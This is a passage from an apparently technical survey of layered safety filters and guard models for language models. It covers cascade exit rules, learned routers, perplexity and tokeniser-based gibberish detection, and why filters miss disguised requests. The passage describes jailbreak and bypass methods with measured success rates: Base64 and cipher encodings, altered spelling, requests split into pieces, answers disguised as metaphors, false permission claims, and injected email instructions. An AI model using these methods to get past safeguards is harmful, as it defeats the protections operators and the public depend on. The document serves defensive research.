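The full cascade missed 1,910 attacks (59.8%), while the neural stage alone missed about 80 (2.5%). The difference of 57 percentage points is the excess miss rate defined in the previous section, so it comes entirely from early exits.

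The neural stage missed few attacks, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless prompts, compared with a false-positive rate of about 4% on the familiar test. The sample is small, but an operator would probably have to raise this stage's threshold before using it on such traffic, and it would then miss more attacks.

Majhi and colleagues trace the early exits to the word-frequency classifier's vocabulary. Words that never appeared in its training data carry almost no weight. A new kind of attack may therefore contain few words that the classifier links to harm, and so get a low score. The classifier has no separate output to indicate a lack of evidence, so a prompt full of unknown words can score as low as a harmless one.

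The paper puts the share of attacks that left the cascade with a confident "harmless" verdict at 72.2%, or 2,307 of 3,196. Its own tables of right and wrong verdicts point to a lower figure. The number 2,307 is the total missed by the version without a neural stage. That version can't escalate anything, so its misses include unsure verdicts as well as confident ones. Adding the neural stage cut the misses by 397, and it can only have caught attacks that escalated. That leaves

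2,307 − 397 = 1,910

and 1,910 / 3,196 = 59.8%.

Even this is an upper limit, because some of the 1,910 attacks may have reached the neural stage and got past it. But that stage missed only about 80 attacks when it ran on the whole test set, so at least 1,830, or about 57% of all attacks, must have exited with confident scores. The true share is between 57% and 60%, which is lower than the paper's figure.

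Majhi and colleagues added a stronger filter as a fourth and final stage, a guard model with two billion parameters called Granite Guardian, but the number of attacks caught rose only from 1,286 to 1,287.

Widening the band helped more. With a margin of 0.05, only scores between 0.45 and 0.55 escalated, and F1 on the unfamiliar test was 0.478. With the default margin of 0.15, it was 0.573. On the familiar test, the same widening changed F1 by only 0.001, so an operator who tuned the band on familiar data would see no reason to accept the extra escalations.

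The right width also depends on the task. On a separate test of toxic language, the classifier's best threshold was 0.15 instead of 0.5, and a margin of 0.15 sent 99.5% of the samples to the neural stage.

The savings on unfamiliar attacks were modest for the protection lost. Majhi and colleagues estimate that the full cascade costs $3.58 per million requests on this data, compared with $6.80 for the neural stage alone. The cascade was also slower, taking 43 milliseconds per request compared with 24, because its word-frequency classifier takes longer to run than the neural network does on a GPU.

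### Whether the attacks were new to the last stage

The neural stage may have had an unfair advantage on the unfamiliar test. Majhi and colleagues used one trained version for all three tests. If its training data included the familiar training set, which mixes all nine sources, it had already been trained on examples from the five "unfamiliar" sources.

Other results in the paper show how much that could matter. Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned as a filter, scored 0.795 on the unfamiliar test in the main comparison and 0.997 after training on the familiar set. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, went from 0.645 to 0.969. Even the word-frequency classifier scored 0.991 on this test in an appendix, up from 0.412, most likely because this version had also trained on all nine sources.

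The GuardChain results are therefore strong evidence that a small stage can be confidently wrong about attacks unlike those in its training data, but weaker evidence that a larger stage would recognise attacks that are also new to it. A defender who relies on the last stage to catch new attacks needs to test it on sources that no stage trained on.

### Errors from the regex stage

A stage can also be confidently wrong by blocking harmless requests. On the familiar test, the word-frequency classifier alone had an F1 of 0.968. Putting the regex stage in front of it lowered this to 0.909. The regex stage decided 18% of the prompts itself, which cut the average time per request from 49 to 32 milliseconds.

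The fall in F1 means that errors roughly tripled. The classifier alone made 199 errors (131 misses and 68 false positives), while an F1 of 0.909 on the same data implies around 600. A pattern list normally only blocks, so most of the additional errors were probably harmless prompts that matched a pattern. Adding the neural stage raised F1 only to 0.911, because prompts that the regex stage had already decided never reached it.

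### Why the cheap classifiers did well on obfuscated text

On the obfuscated test, the word-frequency classifier surprisingly scored 0.948, ahead of the neural stage at 0.927. The two fine-tuned transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) scored far lower, with Gemma-2B at 0.687 and DeBERTa-v3 at 0.684. On these scores alone, a first stage that takes little compute appears to be the better defence against disguised text.

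Differences in training data probably explain much of the ranking, since the neural stage's training included obfuscated examples. According to the paper's description of the tests, models for the obfuscated test trained only on the familiar set. That description is hard to reconcile with the appendices, which list a separately tuned threshold for the word-frequency classifier on obfuscated text. The appendices also include runs where a word-frequency classifier scores 0.35 on the obfuscated test but does very well on the other two.

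The version that scored 0.948 had therefore very probably trained on obfuscated examples, unlike the one that scored 0.35. If the transformers had not trained on such examples either, the fair comparison is 0.687 against 0.35, and the transformers did much better.

The lower-scoring version is confidently wrong about disguised text, much as GuardChain's middle stage was about unfamiliar attacks. Majhi and colleagues paired the neural stage with this version and with a support vector machine (SVM), another type of word-frequency classifier, and widened the band step by step.

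| Margin around 0.5 | LightGBM first: share escalated | LightGBM first: F1 | SVM first: share escalated | SVM first: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.6% | 0.35 | 6.1% | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 0.43 | 19.3% | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 0.51 | 35.9% | 0.72 |
| 0.35 | 34.4% | 0.65 | 54.6% | 0.82 |

At the widest setting, the first stage decides only prompts that score below 0.15 or above 0.85. Both cascades still fall well below the 0.927 that the neural stage achieves alone, even though one of them now runs that stage on more than half of the prompts. Many disguised attacks evidently score below 0.15, too low for any reasonable band to include.

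### Routers that learn when to escalate

An operator can train a small extra model, called a router, to predict which inputs need the stronger filter, instead of relying on the first stage's confidence. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *SafeRoute* for two of Meta's guard models, the one-billion-parameter and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3.

They labelled each training example 1 if the small guard was wrong and the large one right, and 0 otherwise. Escalating corrects a verdict only in the cases labelled 1. They trained the router on the training split of WildGuardMix, and in the test split only 5.27% of examples are such cases. A perfect router would score an F1 of 0.815 on the test split, compared with 0.670 for the small guard alone and 0.709 for the large one. It would beat the large guard by keeping the small guard's verdict wherever only the small guard is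 right.

The router is a three-layer neural network. It reuses as input the internal representation that the small guard has already computed for its own classification, so it needs little extra computation. Because examples labelled 1 were scarce, Lee and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the training data to produce more.

On six benchmarks, the router averaged an F1 of 0.50 at identifying the examples labelled 1. Escalating whenever the small guard was unsure, as measured by the entropy of its verdict, averaged 0.35. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, issued after the researchers fixed an error in how they formatted the small guard's inputs.

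Recalibrating the small guard beforehand made this worse. Temperature scaling, a standard method that divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, lowered the average to 0.26. It sent more inputs to the large guard, including many that the large guard handled no better. Lee and colleagues point out that even perfect calibration of the small guard gives no information about where the large one would do better.

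The router sent 19.7% of examples to the large guard. The combined system's F1 at detecting harm averaged 0.755, about the same as running the large guard on every example.

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a router's mistakes can cost:

risk with the router ≤ risk with a perfect router + *M* × √(probability that the router chooses wrongly)

Risk here is the average of a standard penalty for wrong or uncertain predictions, and *M* measures how far apart the two guards' penalties typically are. The second term is 0.2*M* if the router chooses wrongly on 4% of inputs, and 0.8*M* if it chooses wrongly on 64%. The probability of a wrong choice depends on the inputs the system actually receives, so an operator can estimate it for traffic like the training data, but not for an attack that no one has collected yet.

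SafeRoute handles some distribution shift. Four of its six benchmarks come from sources other than WildGuardMix, and the router's F1 on them ranged from 0.46 to 0.65, no worse overall than on its own source. One of the four, HarmBench, includes several published jailbreak methods. The router used the large guard most often on attacks that rely on persuasion, as a perfect router would have, but the paper reports no separate results for encoded text. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the router depends heavily on representative training data. The router also works from the small guard's internal representation, so if that guard represents a disguised attack much as it represents harmless text, the router has little basis for telling them apart.

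Majhi and colleagues trained a router only on the familiar set, using the word-frequency classifier's score and a few simple text features, such as length. On the familiar test, it escalated 1.1% of prompts and scored 0.980, slightly better than a fixed band with a margin of 0.10. On the obfuscated test, it escalated only 0.4% and scored 0.31, below both the fixed band (0.39) and the classifier alone (0.35). It had learned to accept the classifier's confident scores, which were often wrong on obfuscated text.

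This is consistent with the finding of Jitkrittum and colleagues that learned rules can help under distribution shift. In their experiment, only the frequency of each image type changed. Their models were trained on 500 examples of each common type and 50 of each rare one, and the test set contained all types equally. The larger model was better on the rare types, and the learned rule could detect this because every type appeared in the training data. Jitkrittum and colleagues also found that a learned rule could fit its training examples closely but do poorly on new ones, even when the router was very small.

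Some evidence for routers is more encouraging. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes RouteGuard, which sends each input to a guard that specialises in one area of harm. RouteGuard outperformed single guards and other routers, with especially clear gains on data sources held out of training. The test did not cover new languages or rapidly emerging threats, which are closer to what an attacker would try. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) found in *False Floors* that routers that choose which model answers a request gave little benefit when the test requests came from categories absent from the training data.

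Majhi and colleagues suggest improving their own router by either adding artificially obfuscated examples to its training data or widening the band whenever a second signal indicates that someone has altered the text. One such signal is the share of a prompt's words and phrases that never appeared in the training data. It doesn't depend on the classifier's score, so the router could use it to escalate a prompt that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

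## Why a filter can miss text that the model can read

GuardChain's word-frequency classifier gave low scores to attacks whose words had never appeared in its training data, though a large language model would have understood most of those words. Such blind spots generally arise because the filter and the guarded model interpret the same text differently, and only the model acts on its interpretation.

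Disguising a harmful request helps an attacker only if the model can decode the disguise and the filter can't. The filter can flag a request that it decodes, and the model can't answer one that it fails to decode. An operator can therefore create a blind spot by putting a more capable model behind the same filters.

### The same problem in older security software

Network intrusion detectors of the 1990s copied network traffic and searched it for strings of text typical of known attacks. Data crosses a network in packets, which can arrive out of order, so the detectors had to reassemble them exactly as the receiving machine would. *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (Ptacek and Newsham, 1998) showed that detectors often couldn't do this, because they couldn't reliably predict which packets the receiving machine would accept.

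An attacker can exploit differences between the packets a detector accepts and those the target machine accepts in two ways. In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the machine discards, so the detector reconstructs "ATXTACK" while the machine receives "ATTACK". In an evasion attack, the detector discards a packet that the machine accepts, so the detector reconstructs "ATTCK". In both cases, the detector's search for "ATTACK" finds no match. Making the detector stricter about which packets it accepts reduces insertion but makes evasion easier.

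Vendors could fix some of these errors as ordinary bugs. Others were what Ptacek and Newsham called ambiguities, where the correct interpretation depends on facts outside the traffic. For example, when two pieces of a message overlapped, Windows NT kept the older data while Linux sometimes kept the newer, so the same packets could produce different messages on different machines. A detector needed information about the target's operating system to resolve this. All four popular products they tested were vulnerable to every type of attack they tried.

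MITRE's *CWE-180*, a 2006 entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes a similar mistake within a single program. The program validates an input before converting it to a standard form (canonicalizing it). For example, it might check that a file path begins with a permitted folder, then resolve the path to a location outside that folder. The remedy is to decode and canonicalize the input before validating it. MITRE also warns against decoding the same input twice, because the second pass can produce something dangerous after the check.

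That remedy only partly works for language models. A file system resolves paths by documented rules that a checker can also apply. A language model learned to interpret text from examples, and nobody has a complete list of the encodings, misspellings and indirect phrasings it understands.

### Mismatched generalization

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed mismatched generalization, the explanation that research on encoded requests still starts from. A model trains first on an enormous and varied body of text, then on a much narrower set of safety examples, so it learns abilities that the safety training never covers. A request that relies on one of those abilities can get an answer even when the model would refuse the plain version.

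One of their examples was Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On 32 harmful requests, an attack using it got on-topic answers 34% of the time from GPT-4 and 38% from Claude v1.3. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo was less vulnerable. It gave such answers only 3% of the time, and 91% of its responses were unclear, mainly because it couldn't decode the text.

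Those figures describe the models' own refusals, but Wei and colleagues drew the consequence for filters too. A filter that can't decode a text can't flag what the text means. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. (A later section covers a theorem about filters that fall short of this.)

Simple encodings look much less effective in some recent tests. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tried three on five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and the encodings succeeded 1.3% of the time on average. But *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped one encoding because none of its models could decode it, and left Llama-3.1-8B out of the Base64 test because that model couldn't decode Base64. Low success rates on small models may therefore reflect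 poor decoding rather than good defences, and they are weak evidence about the larger models behind commercial services.

Measured success rates also depend on how responses are scored. In the first of these papers, Base64 requests succeeded against Qwen2.5-14B 1.5% of the time. In the second, which used a different set of requests, about 21% of the same model's responses met a fairly low threshold for harmfulness.

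### Disturbed tokenisation

Before a language model processes text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but the same word with a few odd characters in it breaks into several short fragments. This happens so regularly that *Broken-Token* (2025) could tell Base64 from ordinary text with more than 99% accuracy on four tokenisers, using only the average number of characters per token.

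A filter that learned to associate certain tokens with harm may miss a word when altered spelling breaks it into fragments. A large model can often still work out the word, much as a person can read a sentence full of typing errors.

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) measured the effect on fifteen guard models, seven of which are shown in the table. The test used Russian requests, some in ordinary spelling and some with surface changes such as transliteration, random capitals or inserted symbols.

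| Guard model | Miss rate, ordinary | Miss rate, altered | False positives, ordinary | False positives, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 8% | 15% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6B | 14% | 21% | 7% | 12% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 8B | 10% | 21% | 3% | 3% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 12% | 31% | 3% | 5% |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, 0.6B | 5% | 13% | 2% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 43% | 38% | 2% | 8% |
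| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 38% | 16% | 7% | 24% |

Twelve of the fifteen models missed more harmful requests after the changes. The three Llama Guard models missed fewer but flagged more harmless requests. They may have been responding to the odd appearance of the text, although the test can't confirm this.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro, the researchers' own model, had been trained on five of the eight kinds of alteration, but its miss rate and false-positive rate both rose. In a separate run, it flagged 26% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an easy mistake for anyone who switches between Russian and English.

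In a cascade, a small first stage is the most likely to fail on altered text, and a larger second stage would catch some of what it missed, though the amount varies by model family. In the YuFeng-XGuard family, the alterations raised the miss rate by 19 percentage points for the small model and 11 for the large one. In the Qwen3Guard family, they raised it by 7 points for both. Filtering the model's answer is easier because the answer usually has normal spelling.

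A system can block altered text at a high rate without understanding it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, gave four open chat models requests written in look-alike characters. Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful requests and 99% of the harmless ones, compared with 92% and 10% in plain text. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank Llama first, even though Qwen, unlike Llama, still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. On two of the four models, most of the confusion came from the instructions wrapped around the disguised text rather than from the characters. The study tested chat models rather than filters, but a filter test without harmless examples has the same flaw.

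### Encodings missing from the filter's training data

A full cipher leaves no recognisable fragments of words. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 19 kinds of disguise. Neither guard blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful requests written in cipher.

A miss like this has two possible explanations. The guard may not have recovered the meaning, in which case further training on verdicts won't help and the operator needs a decoder. Or the guard may have represented the meaning internally and still returned "safe", which further safety training could correct. To tell these apart, the researchers trained a probe on each guard's activations to separate harmful from harmless plain text, then applied it unchanged to the disguised text. If the probe still separates harmful from harmless text, the guard has recovered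 at least some of the content.

The researchers put most of their effort into ruling out misleading successes by the probe. The harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and the encodings preserved that difference, so a probe could tell them apart by length alone. In an ordinary significance test, the method appeared to work on 17 of the 19 disguises for one guard and 12 for the other. Controlling for length cut these to 6 and 7, and further checks left 3 for each.

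None of those three was a true cipher, so it remains unknown whether the guards failed to decode the ciphers or decoded them and did nothing. The clearest result came from text interleaved with invisible characters, where the two guards represented the harmful content but still allowed the request in 8 and 7 of 100 cases. Some apparent failures to decode are therefore probably failures to act, although a probe can't show whether the guard could have used that information in its verdict.

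A probe on the guarded model has an advantage here because it uses the model's own interpretation of the text, but it fails when the model can't interpret the text. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested probes on five ciphers that the underlying model couldn't interpret. The probes ranked harmful text above harmless text only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This failure is less serious because a model that can't interpret a request can't usefully answer it either.

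#### Decoding before filtering

CWE-180's solution is to decode input before filtering it, which works well for encodings the designer anticipated. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes Base64 before classifying, and it caught all 100 encoded harmful requests in its test. *DecipherGuard* (2025) reports a substantial improvement over Llama Guard on disguised requests.

The guarded model is the natural choice for decoding disguises that nobody anticipated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Blind, Not Weak* with five guards and eleven kinds of disguise, six of which put the request inside an image. Guards that accept only text blocked none of the image requests, because they never received the image. After the model transcribed the images, block rates rose to between 67% and 90%.

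Transcription also raised the share of harmless requests that the guards blocked, by 9 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and by about 70 for WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. These requests came from a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse wrongly, so the increase would probably be smaller on ordinary traffic.

Decoding can also remove the evidence a filter needs. In the same experiments, transcripts kept about 80% of the important words in the original request, but the model's plain-language restatements kept only 40%. The loss was worst for requests written as program code. The guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, 43.4% of the same requests inside code, and only 18–27% after the model restated the code as prose. Unlike resolving a file path, which has one correct result, restating a request with a language model produces a summary that may leave out the harmful part.

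Zhang and colleagues therefore filtered the text both before and after decoding, and blocked a request if either version was flagged. This let fewer attacks through, but most of the guards then refused 83–91% of the harmless requests in the benchmark.

Averages across disguises also understate the risk from someone who can keep trying. Against the best single guard without decoding, the eleven disguises succeeded between 17% and 20% of the time on average. But at least one of the eleven worked for 66% of the harmful requests on one model and 82% on another.

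#### When a filter on the answer helps

A larger input filter helps with an unusual encoding only if its training covered that encoding. A filter on the answer may still catch the harmful content, because the model may reply in plain language. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran several filters on both requests and answers in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*. One of their attacks encrypted the request, hid it in a programming task and sent it to Llama-3.1-8B.

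OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 5% of these requests and 24% of the answers. Llama Guard flagged 56% of the requests and 61% of the answers, and 20% of the attacks passed it at both points. The check on answers therefore caught 24% of the attacks after the check on requests had missed them. (The attack produced a harmful answer only 38% of the time, so many answers gave a filter little to flag.)

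Those extra catches depend on the exit rule. The answer filter makes them if it runs on every conversation, but in an escalate-on-flag cascade it would never run on that 24%.

### Requests split into harmless-looking parts

An attacker can also break a request into pieces that look harmless separately and have the model put them together. Cunningham and colleagues found that testers got past Anthropic's earlier input filter this way, by scattering the pieces through a longer harmless text. The filter received every word in readable form, but the harmful sentence existed only after the model assembled the pieces.

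The model reassembles the text while it answers, so a later filter stage may well detect the attack. Cunningham and colleagues report that these attacks often became detectable once the model started responding, because the reassembled text tended to resemble ciphers in their filters' training data.

Xin and colleagues found less encouraging results for filters that check the answer. On split requests to Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard flagged 61% of the requests and 16% of the answers, and 28% passed both checks, so checking answers added 11 percentage points. With OpenAI's filter, checking answers added about one point. But only 9% of these attacks produced a harmful answer, so there were few harmful answers for either filter to flag.

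Split requests can also get very confident scores. *Reflex-Guard* gave 60 of them an average score of 0.05 and caught none at its default threshold of 0.25. At a threshold of 0.03, it caught all 60, with no false positives among 2,000 harmless prompts. The scores evidently differed between the two groups, but the default threshold was too high to separate them. An operator who had never collected split requests would have no reason to choose 0.03. With GuardChain's default band, a typical request from this group of 60 would exit at the first stage.

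### Answers that make sense only beside the question

An output filter can also miss text that the model understands, as happened in the jailbreaks that led Anthropic to adopt an exchange classifier. According to Cunningham and colleagues, testers persuaded the model to replace sensitive chemical names with innocent words, or to answer in metaphors and riddles. The question contained the information needed to decode the answer, but the output filter never received the question.

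The input filter receives the key but has no answer to apply it to. A larger output filter of the same kind doesn't reliably help, because the key isn't in the text it receives. Ptacek and Newsham would have called this an ambiguity. An exchange classifier resolves it by reading the question and answer together. Many disguised answers, including those in standard encodings, are recognisable without the question and don't need an exchange classifier.

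### What a disguise costs the attacker

A model performs worse on a task when it also has to work through a disguise. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. They applied two attacks to the questions, both of which split up the request and disguise the answer. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other.

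Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first attack left the model with about 15% of its advantage over guessing, and the second left it with nearly half. The loss may matter more for a long technical procedure than for a multiple-choice test, because one wrong step can ruin the procedure.

The second attack reduced the accuracy of the model's answers less than the first did, so the loss depends on the disguise. Attackers can look for one that gets past the filters and reduces accuracy even less. Defenders therefore can't rely on the answers they miss being wrong as often as they were in the first attack. Neither attack used answers that make sense only when read with the question, so the loss from that kind of disguise is still unmeasured. More capable models may also lose less accuracy, just as GPT-4 could follow Base64 requests that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

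### How often real attackers use encoding

Encoded attacks work against current commercial systems. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reported in August that researchers got encrypted instructions past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini.

But in *Keep going bro, you've got this*, Cisco's security research group Talos found no sophisticated encoding in the prompt logs it examined that month, which attackers had left on machines running AI coding tools. Most of the time, a plain statement that the user had permission was enough. Other attackers claimed to own the systems they were targeting, or described the work as a security competition or a search for bugs that companies pay people to report. Some split risky work across several sessions and files, and one group built its platform around neutral verbs so that individual requests looked innocent.

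A better decoder would not have stopped any of this. When someone falsely claims to own a server, the filter and the model interpret the claim the same way, and neither can check whether it is true. When someone spreads a task over several sessions, every stage that checks one session at a time, including the last and strongest stage, receives only a fragment of the task.

A guard model can miss a harmful request that is worded like ordinary professional work. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), guard models correctly classified 91% of prompts from a public benchmark, but only 24% of new prompts that placed the same kinds of harmful intent in a plausible professional setting.

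The Talos logs are not a representative sample. They come from people who carelessly left them behind, and they mostly concern hacking, spam and stolen credentials. They are weak evidence about careful attackers, or about subjects such as biological weapons, where services filter more strictly and a claim of permission is less likely to work. An attacker who succeeds with one sentence has no reason to try a cipher, so encoding could become more common as services get better at refusing simple approaches.

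## What happens to text labelled as gibberish

Some filters check only whether a text is readable. A gibberish label from such a filter doesn't show whether the text is harmful, because the text could be a disguised request, a line of program code or a message typed in a hurry. The operator has to decide what the filter chain does with labelled text, and that decision usually matters more than the label's accuracy.

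### Perplexity

One common method uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text *x* of *t* tokens,

PPL(*x*) = exp[ −(1/*t*) × Σ log *p*(*xᵢ* | earlier tokens) ]

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to the tokens in a text. Suppose the four tokens of a short sentence have probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of that is 0.1, so the perplexity is 10. If a typo cuts the last probability to 0.000001, the perplexity rises to 100.

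*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example using GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" has 237, and "This film is goodd" has 1,045, so the typo raised perplexity far more than reversing the meaning did.

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that perplexity scores from different models aren't comparable, so an operator who changes the scoring model has to set the threshold again. The choice of model also affects who gets flagged. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English text, and *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, found GPT-2's estimates weaker and less stable in other languages.

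### The perplexity filters of 2023

In 2023 researchers published an automated attack that added a string of tokens to a harmful request. The strings looked like nonsense, so filtering by perplexity was an obvious defence. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that flagged only text with a higher perplexity than any plainly worded request in a public collection of harmful requests. It caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of five chat models.

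The perplexity filter flagged 6.3% of harmless instructions on average, and a version that scored short stretches of text flagged 8.9%. Jain and colleagues considered it untenable to refuse about one in ten harmless requests. They suggested passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the filter and searched for strings with low perplexity. These strings could almost always pass the filter that scored the whole prompt, but only about 20% passed the one that scored short stretches, and by then the attack had lost most of its effect. The limit turned out to be the search software of the time. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) produced attack strings with perplexities well below those of natural prompts, on a toy task where the only forbidden output was the word "purple".

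*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) compared 1,407 machine-made attack prompts with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attacks had a GPT-2 perplexity above 1,000, but some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were very short, while the attacks were long, so the researchers trained a classifier on both perplexity and length. Its F2 score (like F1, but with more weight on recall) was 94.2%. The best single perplexity threshold, about 1,000, scored 87.2% and would have flagged the sentence "This film is goodd".

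The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks in the test data and none of the 23 written by people. Jailbreaks written by people are usually fluent, so their perplexity looks normal. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a perplexity filter tested at five thresholds flagged none of 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, although 346 of the attempts succeeded. Low perplexity is therefore no reason to let a text skip the other filters.

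### Characters per token

A simpler measure needs only the tokeniser:

average characters per token = characters in the text / tokens in the text

Tokenisers break encoded text into short fragments, so it averages few characters per token. *Broken-Token*, the October 2025 paper mentioned in the previous section, illustrates this with 613 characters of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. GPT-4o's tokeniser splits the passage into 128 tokens, an average of 4.8 characters each. After a simple letter substitution, the same 613 characters become 294 tokens and the average falls to 2.1, below the paper's threshold of 2.92 for this tokeniser. A service has to tokenise every input anyway, so the check adds almost no computation.

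The researchers took about 20,000 English prompts from seven public datasets and encoded each in five ways, giving about 120,000 texts in total. The best thresholds for the four tokenisers were between 2.69 and 2.92, and overall accuracy was 99.7% to 99.9%. They appear to have chosen the thresholds and measured accuracy on the same prompts, so accuracy on new text would probably be somewhat lower. Perplexity, which they measured with three small models, didn't clearly separate the encoded prompts from the originals.

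The paper doesn't report a false-positive rate, but one can be estimated from its results. With each tokeniser, accuracy was identical for four of the five encodings, most likely because nearly all the errors were the same ordinary prompts, wrongly flagged each time. Half the texts in each comparison were ordinary, so the 99.6% accuracy with GPT-4o's tokeniser would mean that the filter flagged about 0.8% of ordinary prompts. The rate would be about 0.4% with Llama 3.2's tokeniser and 1.2% with Gemma 3's.

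The method has trouble with Chinese and Arabic, where ordinary text also has few characters per token. The researchers address this with a second tokeniser, GPT-2's, which splits each character in these scripts into pieces. For example, a three-character Chinese greeting becomes six tokens. Each token decodes separately to at least one character, so the decoded pieces have more characters in total than the original text. For text in Latin letters, the two lengths are equal. Comparing the lengths identifies the script but doesn't show whether the text is readable, and the study left out disguised text in Chinese, Arabic and similar scripts.

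### Trained classifiers and language identification

Developers can also train a classifier on examples of nonsense. LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security company Protect AI, uses one with four labels. "Noise" and "word salad" cover the worst text, "mild gibberish" covers sentences such as "Madhur study in a teacher", and "clean" covers the rest. The classifier was 97.4% accurate on validation data, according to its model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

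A person learning English could easily write the "mild gibberish" example. The filter's documentation, Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner*, warns that the model sometimes labels valid text as mild gibberish. In May 2024, Protect AI raised the default threshold to reduce false positives and began letting operators choose which labels count as gibberish.

The scanner handles only English. FlowX AI offers a classifier tested on 26 languages and reports no errors for 18 of them. But each language had only about 30 test examples, and a classifier that misses 10% of gibberish overall would still get 30 out of 30 about 4% of the time. The tested languages include Maltese and Irish but not Arabic, Chinese or Hindi.

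A related check is language identification, which scores a text against a fixed list of languages. An operator can refuse or reroute anything that doesn't clearly match a supported language. AppSec Santa's product listing, *LLM Guard*, says that LLM Guard has a language scanner separate from its gibberish scanner. A low score for every language can mean that the text is encoded, but it can also mean that the text is in an unlisted language, mixes two languages or is too short to classify.

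### Short unreadable parts of long prompts

An average over a whole prompt can hide a short unreadable part. Suppose 980 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens are ordinary text with a perplexity of 20 and the other 20 are noise with a perplexity of 2,000. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so the whole prompt scores only about 22. Characters per token has the same problem. If the ordinary part averages 4.8 and the noise 2.1, the whole prompt averages 4.75.

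The usual solution is to score the prompt in short windows and flag it if any window crosses the threshold. In this example, a 20-token window over the noise has a perplexity of 2,000. But more windows mean more chances for a false positive. If a window of harmless text has a probability *f* of crossing the threshold, and the windows are independent, a harmless prompt with *n* windows gets flagged with probability

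1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *f*, the false-positive rate per window, is 0.1% and errors are independent, the chance of wrongly flagging a prompt is about 1% for 10 windows and 9.5% for 100. People who paste in long documents are therefore the most likely to be wrongly flagged, and an operator who starts using windows needs a stricter threshold for flagging each one.

Jain and colleagues set a separate threshold for windows of ten tokens. The false-positive rate still rose on average, but the change depended on which chat model scored the text. The rate rose from 5.7% to 16.2% with one model and fell slightly with two others.

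Google DeepMind got better results on a narrower task. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for hostile instructions hidden in emails that Gemini retrieves for a user. The filter worked best with windows of 20 tokens, catching 81% of attacks made of unreadable strings with no false positives, or 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%. As expected, it did poorly against readable attacks.

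*Broken-Token* also proposes checking five-token windows to find encoded text inside a normal message. It shows the method working on one example but reports no error rates. A product code or an unusual surname can fill much of a five-token window, so the false-positive rate could be well above the rate for whole prompts.

### Harmless text that looks like noise

Published false-positive rates vary widely, partly because researchers chose different thresholds and different harmless text.

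| Filter | Harmless text | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole prompt (Jain and colleagues) | Everyday instructions | 6.3% on average, 2.7% to 11.1% by scoring model |
| Perplexity of ten-token windows (Jain and colleagues) | The same | 8.9% on average, 2.5% to 16.2% by scoring model |
| Characters per token (*Broken-Token*) | English prompts | About 0.4% to 1.2%, inferred from accuracy |

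NVIDIA's toolkit NeMo Guardrails has two more such filters. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the first scores the beginning and end of a prompt separately, and it caught 49 of 50 machine-made attacks while flagging 0.04% of harmless prompts. NVIDIA guaranteed the 49 catches by setting the threshold at the second-lowest score among those same 50 attacks, so the detection rate is less impressive than it looks. The second filter divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, so it targets long, fluent text. It caught 31% of a broader set of jailbreaks and flagged 7.4% of harmless prompts.

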